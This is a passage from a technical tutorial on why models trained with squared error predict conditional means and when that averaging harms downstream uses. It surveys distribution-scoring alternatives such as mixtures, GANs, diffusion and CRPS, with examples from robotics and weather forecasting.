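- If the repeats are not truly identical, because they come from different people or because a viewer already knows the film, the ceiling comes out too low.
- If repeats share noise, such as a slow drift of the scanner, the ceiling comes out too high.
- With few repeats and a weak signal it also tends to come out too high, because the usual formulas replace negative estimates with zero.

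If a model beats its estimated ceiling on fresh data, the estimate was too low. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by that bound.

Shared distortions are harder to notice. *RiboUnmix* (Martino, Skibinski and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments that record where ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, sit along a strand of RNA. A laboratory's procedure can distort all of its replicates in the same way. The distortion is then part of the conditional mean, and a model can improve its score by learning it. The ceiling estimated from replicates is therefore right for predicting that laboratory's recordings but wrong for predicting the underlying biology.

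Most datasets have no exact repeats, so the fallback is pairs of similar inputs. For two independent examples with the same conditional variance σ², half the squared difference has the expected value

σ² + ½(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))².

The extra term makes the estimate too high whenever the mean differs between the neighbours. *Optimal variance estimation without estimating the mean function* (Tong, Ma and Wang, 2013) removes most of this bias by plotting half the squared difference between the targets of each nearby pair against the squared distance between their inputs. It then fits a straight line and takes the line's value at distance zero as the variance estimate. The method assumes that σ² is the same everywhere, and its accuracy still depends on how close the paired points are. In a simulation with 30 points on a sine wave and little noise, pairing points up to five places apart gave about four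 times the squared error of pairing them up to three apart.

The estimate also depends on which inputs the distance covers. For the acidity of 112 American lakes, Tong and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.082 given the calcium concentration, 0.088 given the location and 0.054 given both. In video, two frames can match in almost every pixel and differ in the one object that determines what happens next. The estimate then counts a predictable difference as chance, and the engineer stops improving the model too early. Consecutive frames of one clip cause the opposite error, because they are near neighbours that share an outcome and so make the future look more predictable than it is.

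### Comparing the spread of predictions and targets

The last two checks need only predictions and targets. Since the ceiling on R² is Var(m)/Var(y), a model at the conditional mean has

Var(f) / Var(y) = R².

More generally, the ratio equals R² whenever the residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with the predictions. Comparing the two is therefore the residual test with the prediction as the only probe, which makes it easy to pass. In the small example, the straight line's predictions have variance 10, so its ratio is 10/12, which equals its R² of 0.833 even though half of its squared error is removable. A model that predicts the overall average for every input also passes, because its ratio and R² are both 0.

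Failing the check is more informative than passing it. A variance ratio above R² means that the predictions vary too much, because the model has memorised noise or draws samples. A perfect sampler for the small example would have a squared error of 2, the same as the straight line, but a variance ratio of 1. A ratio below R² means that scaling the predictions up around their average would reduce the error. For vectors, variance should be compared in separate directions as well as in total. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) includes a proof that the conditional mean never varies more than the targets in any direction, so excess variance in one direction is enough to rule out the conditional mean. The check also has to use single predictions, because in the long Lorenz-96 simulation the variance of the slow variables was right even though the polynomial missed about a quarter of the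 variance at each step.

For images and weather maps, the same comparison works separately for each wavelength. At each one, the optimum that Subich and colleagues derived for squared error is

√(power of prediction / power of target) = coherence,

where power is the squared strength of the waves and coherence is the correlation between predicted and true waves. According to the theory in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, the missing power at each scale is then exactly the conditional variance there. In its comparison of the ten weather models, the seven trained with squared error lost fine-scale power in a similar way despite their different designs. Five days ahead, they had less than half the true power at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day 15 the loss had reached about 1,300 km. The three models trained with losses that score distributions kept theirs. This is good evidence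 that the loss causes the deficit, but the study did not measure the conditional variance separately, so it does not confirm that the two are equal.

An undertrained model can also pass this check, as GraphCast did early in the training run that Subich and colleagues tracked. Random speckle also adds power at fine scales, so noise can produce a spectrum that matches the target's, which can be detected only from the coherence.

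A simpler measure of sharpness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. On the six-pixel strip, it is 2 for each true frame and 1 for the mean frame, which has two half-bright balls. Embeddings have no wavelengths or neighbouring pixels, so predictions have to be compared with targets along the directions in which the targets vary most. Sentence vectors can instead be checked by decoding the prediction to text and encoding that text again.

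## When the average is good enough and when it does harm

Predicting the conditional mean is good enough when the user needs only quantities that are linear in the target, such as totals, differences and weighted sums. Any other quantity computed from the mean can be wrong, sometimes badly.

### The linear-use test

Let g(y) be the quantity that a user computes from the target y. If g is linear, meaning that g(y) = a·y + b for a fixed vector a and a fixed number b, then

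E[g(y)|x] = E[a·y + b | x]

= a·E[y|x] + b = g(E[y|x]).

When g is linear, applying it to the conditional mean gives the expected value of g, whatever the shape of the conditional distribution. On the six-pixel strip, total brightness is linear in the pixels, and it is 1 in both true frames and in the mean frame, even though the mean frame shows two ghosts.

If g is continuous but not linear, there are two targets u and v for which g at the midpoint differs from the average of g(u) and g(v). When those two targets are equally likely, the mean gives the wrong value. The difference

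E[g(y)|x] − g(E[y|x])

is the Jensen gap. Jensen's inequality says that it is never negative if g is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards.

Wind power is a convex function of wind speed. It grows with the cube of the speed because faster air carries more energy per kilogram and more kilograms arrive each second. Suppose tomorrow's wind will be 5 or 15 m/s with equal probability, so the mean is 10 m/s, and power is measured in units of speed cubed.

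| Quantity | Computed from the mean speed | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the air travels in an hour | 36 km | 36 km |
| Power in the wind | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| Power from a turbine that levels off at 12 m/s | 1,000 | 926.5 |
| Probability of wind above 12 m/s | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow at 5 or 15 m/s, so a squared-error forecast predicts the mean, 10 m/s. This forecast gives the correct average distance the air travels in an hour, because distance is linear in speed. Power is proportional to the cube of speed, so it averages (125 + 3,375)/2 = 1,750 units, but the mean speed gives only 1,000, which is more than 40% too low. If a turbine's output stops rising at 12 m/s, a 15 m/s wind yields only 1,728 units. The average output is then 926.5 units, so the 1,000 calculated from the mean speed is too high.

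For a smooth g, the gap is roughly half the second derivative of g at the mean, times the conditional variance. For the cube, that is ½ · 60 · 25 = 750, which is exact here because the two speeds lie symmetrically around the mean. If the wind were 9 or 11 m/s instead, the variance would be 1 and the gap only 30, about 3% of the power. Estimating the conditional variance from repeats or near neighbours therefore helps show whether the gap matters for a nonlinear use.

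This approximation fails when the outcome depends on a threshold and the mean lies close to it, because even a small spread then matters. It also hides the events people most want to know about. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* cites Storm Ciarán, for which leading AI models tracked the cyclone well but predicted peak winds 8–9 m/s lower than a physics-based model did. Averaging would produce that error, but the rarity of extremes in the training data would also lower the predicted peaks.

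The simplest remedy is to predict g(y) instead of y. A network trained with squared error on the cube of the wind speed learns to output 1,750 directly, and one trained on a 0-or-1 label for "above 12 m/s" learns to output the probability, 0.5. This works only if the engineer knows g in advance and g produces a manageable list of numbers.

### Planning with the average next state

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its value function estimates the total future reward to expect from each state. Some agents also learn a model of their surroundings and plan by simulating what would happen next. An expectation model predicts only the average next state, and Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019) showed in *Planning with Expectation Models* when that is enough.

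They describe each state by a vector of features φ and make the value linear in it, v(φ) = w·φ, with learned weights w. A planning step moves the value of the current state towards the expected reward r plus the value of the next state φ′, reduced by a discount factor γ:

E[r + γ w·φ′] = E[r] + γ w·E[φ′].

The right-hand side contains only averages, so an expectation model gives exactly the same update as a model of the whole distribution. A linear value function is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the raw state.

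Wan and colleagues also give an example of what the average loses. An action switches on one of two features, each with probability ½, and never both. The average would also be (½, ½) if the two features came on together half the time and were both off otherwise. They suggest adding a third feature that is 1 only when both are on. Its average of 0 shows that the two never come on together. This is the same remedy as predicting the cube of the wind speed, but it can require a very large number of extra targets. The pairwise products and squares of a 1,024-number SONAR sentence vector would add more than half a million.

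The result breaks if the model has not reached the true mean. In a two-state example, Wan and colleagues fitted the best model that was linear in the features. Planning with it led to a weight of 0.953, while real experience gave 8.89. The best nonlinear model avoids this error if planning starts from the same mix of states as the training data.

The other is a choice that the agent makes after the uncertainty resolves. Suppose a catcher behind the screen sees which side the ball takes before moving, and scores 1 for going to that side and −1 for going to the other. With the ball at y = −1 or +1, going right is worth y and going left is worth −y. The better action always scores 1, so the position is worth 1. At the mean, y = 0, both actions score 0, so a planner that uses the mean assigns the position a value of 0. This value is wrong because the larger of the two action values is not linear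 in y, although each action value is.

This problem arises when an agent stores a value for every action and plans by picking the best action at the predicted next state. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that an expectation model can't support this kind of planning when outcomes are random, and that the agent has to store state values instead. In its counterexample, an agent that learned action values from real experience reached the optimal policy, but one that planned with an expectation model did not. Some newer planning models avoid predicting the average state by training directly on reward and value.

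### Choosing the cheapest option

The linear-use test also applies to many decisions that depend on uncertain quantities, which operations researchers call predict-then-optimise problems. Suppose a delivery driver must choose a route before knowing how long each road will take. Let c be the vector of road times, and let z have a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road. The trip takes c·z minutes, and its expected duration given the available information x is E[c|x]·z. The driver can therefore find the route with the shortest expected duration using only the average time for each road, even if some roads are either clear or jammed and the jams tend to happen together.

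Average travel times aren't enough to choose a route when there is a deadline. Suppose the motorway takes 20 or 60 minutes with equal probability and the back road always takes 45. The motorway is faster on average, at 40 minutes, but if a parcel has to arrive within 50 minutes, the motorway makes it late half the time and the back road never does. The averages can't rank the routes here because lateness is not linear in travel time. Averages also fail when it is uncertain which routes exist. If a bridge is open on half of all days, its average state is half open, which never occurs, so a driver can't plan a route from that average.

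Even with a linear cost, the guarantee holds only for a predictor that has reached the mean. Predictions of 34 and 46 minutes for the motorway both miss the mean by 6 minutes, so they have the same average squared error. A driver given the first still takes the motorway, but a driver given the second takes the back road, which is 5 minutes slower on average. Squared error therefore does not rank imperfect predictors by the quality of the decisions they lead to, which is one reason to train on the cost of the decision itself.

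### Steering between two lanes

Averaging does the most obvious harm when the prediction is an action. Henning, in *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash*, describes a network that predicts a steering angle from a front-camera image. Where a lane splits in two, some human drivers go left and others go right, and squared error trains the network to steer between them, off the road. The same averaging can steer the car into an obstacle that drivers pass on either side. Henning noticed that almost everyone in the self-driving literature trained steering networks with squared error. In a real car, navigation goals and lane detection could catch some of these errors.

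The paper behind Henning's example asks whether a network that also reports its uncertainty would be safer. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, compared three kinds of model on a one-dimensional problem with two correct answers:

- A normal distribution with a fixed spread, which is equivalent to squared error, found the midpoint. Its stated confidence was whatever value the engineer had set, so the car could crash confidently.
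- A normal distribution with a learned spread found the right mean and the right variance. The large variance is a warning, but the car would still drive between the lanes.
- A normalising flow, a network that can represent distributions of almost any shape, found both answers. Each sample was a usable angle, although a navigation system would still have to decide which lane the car needs.

Cervera and colleagues also tried treating the network's weights as uncertain, a common way to estimate what a network has not learned. Within the range of the training data, this uncertainty vanished because the network had identified the mean correctly. An engineer could easily misread that as a sign that the predicted steering angle was reliable.

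An averaged action can be dangerous when the actions between the demonstrated ones aren't valid. If some drivers brake gently and others a little harder, anything in between is also valid, so the average is a good way to brake.

### Whether robot policies need to represent several actions

Robots often learn by behavioural cloning, in which a network called a policy learns to copy the actions of human demonstrators. Many recent policies use diffusion or flow matching, generative methods that turn random noise into an action in several steps and can return different actions for the same observation. A common explanation for their success is that the demonstrations are "multimodal", meaning that people act in distinct ways in the same situation, and a regression policy averages these incompatible actions.

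In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks. They trained flow policies and regression policies with the same architectures, setting the noise input to zero for regression. Regression came within 5% of flow on all but a handful of tasks. The exceptions were tasks that demand high precision, such as inserting one part into another, rather than those known for having several solutions.

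Even in states chosen for their ambiguity, such as one where the robot could push a T-shaped block round either side, the actions sampled from a flow policy formed one cluster. Averaging 64 samples before acting should greatly lower the scores if the samples disagree, but they fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 for pushing the block, from 0.99 to 0.97 for a set of kitchen tasks and from 0.80 to 0.76 for hanging up a tool. This shows that the flow policies had not learned distinct actions, although the demonstrations may still have contained them.

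In a third test, Pan and colleagues removed the ambiguity from the data by collecting new demonstrations from a policy with its randomness switched off. Flow still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64, so multimodality can't be the whole explanation. But the gap shrank to 8 points from 20 with the original human demonstrations, where the scores were 0.78 and 0.58. Conflicting demonstrations may account for part of the original gap, though the new data may also have been easier to copy for other reasons.

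Their own explanation is that flow policies benefit from noise during training combined with several supervised steps of computation. To test it, they built a two-step regression policy. The first step predicts an action, and the second, trained on slightly noisy versions of the correct action, refines it. The policy returns one action and doesn't model a distribution. On the hardest of the four task sets in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for ordinary squared-error regression.

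Regression was also competitive in other comparisons on LIBERO. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted the same pretrained robot model with regression and with diffusion. Regression had an average success rate of 95.3% and took 0.07 seconds to produce a batch of eight actions, while diffusion had a success rate of 95.4% and took 1.9 seconds. Kim and colleagues used absolute error, however, so their result is only weak evidence about averaging. The choice between squared and absolute error can matter more than the choice between regression and flow, as on the hardest LIBERO set, where the absolute-error policy of Pan and colleagues scored only 62.4%.

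The best evidence that averaging can do harm comes from a task built to be ambiguous. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a surgical robot had to grasp tissue from either of two sides while avoiding a delicate region. Each policy was run 20 times. The regression policy entered the delicate region every time and never succeeded, while a flow policy succeeded 19 times. A third policy had learned only one of the two sides but still succeeded 17 times, because the robot needed only one valid action.

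Datres and colleagues also estimated how often the usual benchmarks are ambiguous. For a given state, they gathered similar states from other demonstrations and counted the clusters among the actions that followed. On artificial tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 correct routes, the method returned 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. The table gives the method's estimates for robot data over the next ten actions, along with the scores of two policies at the end of training.

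| Task | Estimated distinct actions per state | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, success rate | 1.01 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Meta-World, success rate | 1.04 | 57.7% | 34.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, score out of 1 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pushing two blocks, score out of 2 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| Kitchen tasks, score out of 4 | 1.14 | 2.76 | 2.53 |
| Grasping real tissue, successes | 1.47 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

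In simulation, neither method wins consistently, and some of the differences come from unstable training. The flow policy for pushing two blocks scored 1.61 earlier in training and then got worse. Other generative policies did better than flow on Meta-World, where the best reached 73.5%. Regression fails completely only on the real-tissue task, which is also the only task with much ambiguity.

An average close to 1 can still include a few states where the choice matters. Datres and colleagues point out that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at branching points. Once a small error pushes the robot towards one side, its next observation is no longer ambiguous, and a policy that replans often can continue from there. Pan and colleagues add that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations, so a network rarely sees two conflicting actions for nearly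 the same input and can learn to switch sharply between them instead of averaging.

*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a policy that starts from the robot's recent motion and adds noise only where similar past motions led to different next actions, as at a junction. In four real-world tasks, its average success rate was 16.67% higher than that of an ordinary flow policy, and it took 83.2% less time to compute its actions.

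Generative policies may also have an advantage unrelated to choosing between actions. In *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026), regression and flow versions of the same network both did well at closing a box in the conditions they had trained on. When the surroundings changed, the regression version failed and the flow version held up much better. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations but differed once the robot drifted into unfamiliar states.

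The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that regression averages conflicting actions when the data contain them, and that the standard benchmarks contain few such conflicts. Neither has measured large collections of real demonstrations by many people, where conflicts should be more common. For now, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing regression and generative policies on the task to choose between them.

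### Scores, viewers and other networks

An accuracy score can make the average look better than it is. Berlati, Scheel and colleagues (2020), in *Ambiguity in Sequential Data*, study forecasts such as the path of a cyclist approaching a roundabout, where several exits are possible. If a model returns several paths and the score averages their errors, the mean path scores best even though it is incorrect. If only the closest path is scored, a model can do well by guessing many different paths. Berlati and colleagues propose finding all the plausible outcomes for an input, then penalising the model both for predictions far from every outcome and for outcomes that no prediction comes near.

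People can often allow for the blur in a prediction if they know it is an average. On a weather map, they can read a faint band of rain as uncertainty about where the rain will fall, while someone who takes the map literally will expect drizzle across the whole band.

An averaged prediction can do harm when another network takes it as input. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the output for an average input generally differs from the average output. The ReLU, a common building block, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a ball is equally likely to be at −1 or +1, the ReLU's average output is ½, but for the mean position of 0 it returns 0. Averaging images of the ball gives two half-bright balls. A network trained on real images had no such examples in its training data, so its response to them is hard to predict.

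The problem compounds when a model takes its own predictions as input, as weather models do. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* proves that an averaged state generally does not obey the equations that every real state obeys, and the error is a Jensen gap. For example, the heat carried by wind depends on wind speed times temperature. If the air is equally likely to be slow and cool (5 m/s, 10 °C) or fast and warm (15 m/s, 20 °C), the product averages 175, but the product of the averages is 150. The missing 25 is the covariance of speed and temperature, which averaging removes.

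| Use of the prediction | When the average is good enough | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | The score is squared error and the user really wants the expected value | Score the predictions on the final use |
| Threshold or extreme event | Almost never | Predict the probability of the event |
| Action | Actions between the correct ones are also valid, or the input already settles the choice | Train a policy that commits to one valid action |
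| Human viewer | The viewer wants an expected value and knows that the picture shows one | Show several possible outcomes |
| Input to another network | The network is close to linear across the spread of possible targets | Train on the network's final output, or pass it samples |

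## Losses that score the whole distribution

Producing several possible outcomes, or one valid outcome instead of an average, requires a model that represents p(y|x) and can draw samples from it. Feeding noise to a network while keeping squared error doesn't produce such a model, because training removes the randomness, as Chen proved. The loss has to score a distribution. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Negative log-likelihood and the energy score both have this property. Adversarial and diffusion training are other methods for learning the same distribution.

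### Mixtures and best-of-K heads

A mixture density network outputs the weights, means and spreads of K normal distributions. For a target that is a single number, the loss is

−log Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²),

where πₖ is the weight of component k and N is the normal density. To draw a prediction, the program picks a component with probability πₖ and then draws from its normal distribution. For the ball that reappears at −1 or +1, two narrow components of weight ½ describe the outcome well.

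If the ball always lands exactly on an edge, the density there grows without limit as the components narrow. The loss then has no lower bound, so engineers set a minimum σ. The number of components is a harder problem. Ten balls behind ten screens have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint outcomes, and a mixture over whole frames with fewer components has to average some of them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MMPD*, compared losses on one time-series network and scored the closest of each model's three most probable forecasts. On a benchmark of electricity-transformer readings, the error was 0.348 with squared-error training, 0.289 with a mixture of distributions and 0.269 with a diffusion loss. When each model had to give a single forecast, the mixture did worst, with an error of 0.358 against 0.350 for squared error and 0.337 for diffusion. The mixture's log-normal component also produced outliers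 so extreme that the mixture's probabilistic score was infinite on some datasets.

A simpler method gives the network K output heads, each of which makes a complete prediction, and sends the error signal only to the head closest to the truth. The loss is

minₖ ‖y − fₖ(x)‖².

Each head learns the average of the targets that it predicts better than the other heads do, as in k-means clustering. With two heads, one learns to predict the ball at the left edge and the other at the right, and the loss falls to zero. But the heads don't give the probability of each outcome. They would make the same two predictions if the ball went left 90% of the time, so a separate output would have to learn the probabilities. A head that starts far from every target may never make the best prediction, and so never train.

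*Multi-Outputs Is All You Need For Deblur* (Liu, Qiao and Dou, 2022) tested a network with several output heads on motion-blurred photographs, where any of several slightly shifted sharp images could be the right answer. Choosing the best head for each test image raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio by up to 0.18 decibels, cutting squared error by about 4%. But that choice requires the true image. The best single head, which a user could run without it, gained at most 0.08 decibels, cutting squared error by less than 2%.

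### Categories, and why their average does no harm

Another option is to divide the targets into categories, such as brightness levels for a pixel or words for a gap in a sentence. The network outputs a probability qⱼ for each category, the loss is the cross-entropy, and a prediction is a random draw from q.

Cross-entropy learns a conditional mean too, which seems to invite the same trouble as squared error. To see why it doesn't, write category j as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. If the categories have probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the average one-hot vector is

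p₁·(1, 0, …, 0) + p₂·(0, 1, …, 0) + … + p_K·(0, 0, …, 1) = (p₁, p₂, …, p_K).

The mean is the list of probabilities, so it is the whole distribution. Cross-entropy finds it because

−Σ pⱼ log qⱼ = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ + Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when q = p. Squared error on one-hot vectors has the same minimum, so the encoding of the target, rather than the choice between these two losses, prevents the blurring.

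On the six-pixel strip, with the ball in pixel 2 or pixel 5, the mean frame was (0, ½, 0, 0, ½, 0). As an image, it shows two balls at half brightness. But the same numbers are also the correct probabilities of the ball being in each pixel, and sampling a position from them puts one full ball in pixel 2 or pixel 5.

*Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* compares regression with cross-entropy on a 100-state chain. Their root-mean-square errors were almost the same, but the KL divergence from the true probabilities was 14.06 for regression and 0.017 for cross-entropy. The regression figure is so large partly because the comparison assigned a probability of 1 to the state nearest the regression output, but someone who takes a single forecast literally would read it the same way.

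The mean of a distribution can be computed from its probabilities. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a text generator. It trains a network with cross-entropy to give a probability for each token, then averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. At the optimum, this average is the vector that squared error on embeddings would have learned. The mean alone doesn't determine the probabilities, since a mean ball position of 0 also fits a ball that always stops in the middle.

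Most targets have too many possible values to list each one as a category. If the network gives each pixel its own probability and the program draws the pixels independently, half of the strips will wrongly show two balls or none. Autoregressive models avoid this by drawing one element at a time and feeding each draw back as input, so once pixel 2 is drawn bright, the probability that pixel 5 is bright falls to zero. For images, an autoencoder can first learn a codebook, which is a list of typical patch vectors. It then replaces each patch with the number of its nearest entry, so the image becomes a short sequence of categories.

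### Adversarial losses

In a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator G(x, z) turns the input and some random noise z into a target. A discriminator D(x, y) estimates the probability that y is a real target for x. The discriminator tries to raise

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

and the generator tries to lower it. A new prediction takes a new z and a single pass through the generator.

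An adversarial loss adds no penalty when the generator draws the ball on the right but it went left, because a full ball at either edge looks real. The discriminator can easily detect that an averaged frame with two pale balls is fake. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator's loss is lowest when its distribution equals the true one.

In practice, training the two networks against each other can be unstable. The generator can also collapse onto a few outcomes, for example by always drawing the ball on the left. Lee, Ha and Kim (2019), in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, trained networks to turn maps of labelled regions into street photographs. With the adversarial loss alone, the images were not realistic, which is why most such systems add a squared or absolute error.

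### Diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models train with squared error and still produce sharp samples. In the flow-matching version, training mixes a true target y with random noise ε,

yₜ = (1 − t)·y + t·ε,

where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives x, yₜ and t and predicts y. Under squared error it learns E[y | x, yₜ], the average of the targets that fit both the input and the current noisy sample. As the noise falls, fewer targets fit, until only one is left and the average is that target.

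To draw a prediction, the sampler starts from pure noise, asks the network for its guess ŷ, moves a small part of the way towards it, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level. With step size h, the update is

yₜ₋ₕ = yₜ + (h/t)·(ŷ − yₜ).

For the ball, the exact average is tanh((1 − t)·yₜ/t²). The table shows a ten-step run starting from a noise value of 0.5.

| Noise level t | Noisy sample | Network's guess |
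|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

The sample ends at the right edge, and a sample that started at −0.5 would end at the left. At full noise the model predicts 0, the midpoint that ordinary regression also gives, because pure noise carries no information about which side the ball is on. The early steps move the sample only slightly, and which side of 0 it starts on determines which edge it reaches. With two steps instead of ten, the same starting value leads to 0.46, where the ball never appears, and with one step it leads to 0.

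Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionBrowser*, saw the same thing in four-frame videos of a white dot that moves left, moves right or stays still. Early in sampling, the network's guess at the final video was a superposition of these outcomes. A 20-step sampler and a version distilled to run in one step both produced videos with several dots or none, which never occurred in training. To preview unfinished videos, they replaced the single decoder with several branches, gave each branch its own loss, and added a loss on the branches' average. The branches then settled on different outcomes.

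*Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* provides another check using fluid simulations, with the same network trained by regression and as a diffusion model. Individual diffusion samples kept the small eddies, but the average of ten samples lost them and had nearly the same strength at each wavelength as the regression forecast. Total momentum should have stayed constant, and it drifted by no more than 0.05% in the reference runs. It grew by 2–5% in the regression forecasts, while representative diffusion samples stayed within 0.5% of the reference.

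### The energy score and CRPS

A network with a noise input can also learn from a loss that compares its samples both with the truth and with each other. Let Y′ and Y″ be two independent samples for the same input. The energy score is

E‖Y′ − y‖ − ½·E‖Y′ − Y″‖.

The loss has two terms. The first is smaller when samples are closer to the truth, and the second lowers the loss when samples differ from each other. When the target is a single number, this loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The network makes each prediction in one pass with fresh noise.

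For the ball, every forecast on or between the edges has an average distance of 1 from the truth. Always predicting the midpoint, or always the right edge, scores 1. A forecast that picks either edge with probability ½ scores 1 − ½ = ½, since two of its samples are on average 1 apart. This works only if the distances are not squared. With squared distances, the second term exactly cancels the samples' variance, leaving the squared error of their mean, which does not depend on their spread. For a forecast with no spread, CRPS is the absolute error, as *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) notes.

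On images and weather maps, engineers usually compute CRPS at each point and average, which ignores how the points fit together. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a weather model, argues that shuffling samples from the true distribution separately at every point leaves the score unchanged, because each point keeps the same set of values, even though the shuffled maps are nonsense. On the six-pixel strip, the correct forecast and its shuffled version, which often draws two balls or none, both have a total CRPS of 0.5. The energy score of the whole strip is 0.35 for the correct forecast and 0.43 for the shuffled one. *FourCastNet 3* instead adds a second CRPS on the strengths of the waves that make up the map.

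Training with only two samples has a further weakness. The unbiased estimate, called fair CRPS, is

½·(|a − y| + |b − y| − |a − b|)

for samples a and b. If a equals y, the loss is 0 wherever b is. *FourCastNet 3* therefore starts training with the ordinary, slightly biased estimate and a larger set of samples, and switches to the fair one later.

### A perfect sampler has twice the squared error

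Suppose a sampler reproduces p(y|x) exactly. Let Y be the true target, Y′ the sample, m their shared conditional mean and V the conditional variance. Then

E‖Y′ − Y‖² = E‖Y′ − m‖² + E‖Y − m‖² − 2·E[(Y′ − m)·(Y − m)].

Each of the first two terms equals V. The last term is zero because, given the input, the sample and the truth are independent and both have mean m. The squared error is therefore 2V, twice that of the conditional mean. *PRISM* (2026) extends this to imperfect samplers. If a sampler has the right mean but a variance of V₀, its error is V + V₀, which rises from V to 2V as V₀ rises from 0 to V. In the fluid experiment, the diffusion model's root-mean-square error was 0.109 and the regression network's was 0.090, so the diffusion model had about 45% more squared error, even though its physics was better. Squared error is therefore the wrong way to rank the two models if the eddies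 matter.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves a general version of this conflict for image restoration. Distortion is the average error against the original image. Perceptual quality is how close the distribution of restored images is to that of real images. If the two distributions match, an observer can't tell restored images from real ones better than chance. Below a certain distortion, any further reduction makes the best attainable perceptual quality worse. This holds for every measure of distortion, though the conflict is milder for some measures than for others.

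Perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, an increase of 3 decibels. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging images and found that the most realistic had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times the lowest, or about twice the squared error.

Achieving perceptual quality can add less squared error than sampling does, because perceptual quality in this sense concerns the outputs over all inputs together. Suppose x and y are each normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The conditional mean, 0.8x, has a squared error of 0.36, and a perfect sampler has 0.72. Predicting y = x has an error of only 0.40, and its outputs have exactly the distribution of real targets. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that it is usually possible to improve on sampling in this way. The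 exception is a target whose components are each either completely determined by the input or independent of it, like the ball's side.

But predicting y = x gives one answer per input and no information about the alternatives. It also sacrifices agreement with the input. *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that only a sampler from p(y|x) can both have perfect perceptual quality and always return an image that fits the compressed file. The fine detail in a sample is still only one plausible version among many. This matters in medical imaging, where Blau and Michaeli suggest that low distortion may matter more than realism.

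### Weather forecasting as a test case

Researchers have tested most of these remedies in weather models using the same data, a reconstruction of past global weather called ERA5. This work began with the smoothing that Subich and colleagues measured in GraphCast. *FastNet* (2025) lost strength in waves shorter than about 4,000 km when trained with squared error, and much less with the kind of loss that Subich and colleagues used. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), a similar change to the loss restored much of the missing detail in temperature and humidity, though the squared-error model generally had a slightly lower root-mean-square error, as the theory predicts.

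Those models still return one forecast. Forecasting centres instead run an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty. The standard for comparison is ENS, the 50-member ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs on a physics-based model. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time.

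To find out how much the choice of loss matters, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, trained one network design, ATLAS, with three methods: diffusion, CRPS with an added wave term, and stochastic interpolants, which are related to flow matching but start from the current weather instead of pure noise. All three versions beat ENS on most variables. The table gives the time each needs on one graphics processor, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

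| Model | Training | Time per step | Hours forecast per step | Time for 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | diffusion | 140 s | 12 | 70 min |
| ATLAS | stochastic interpolants | 94 s | 6 | 94 min |
| ATLAS | diffusion | 88 s | 6 | 88 min |
| ATLAS | CRPS | 3.3 s | 6 | 3.3 min |

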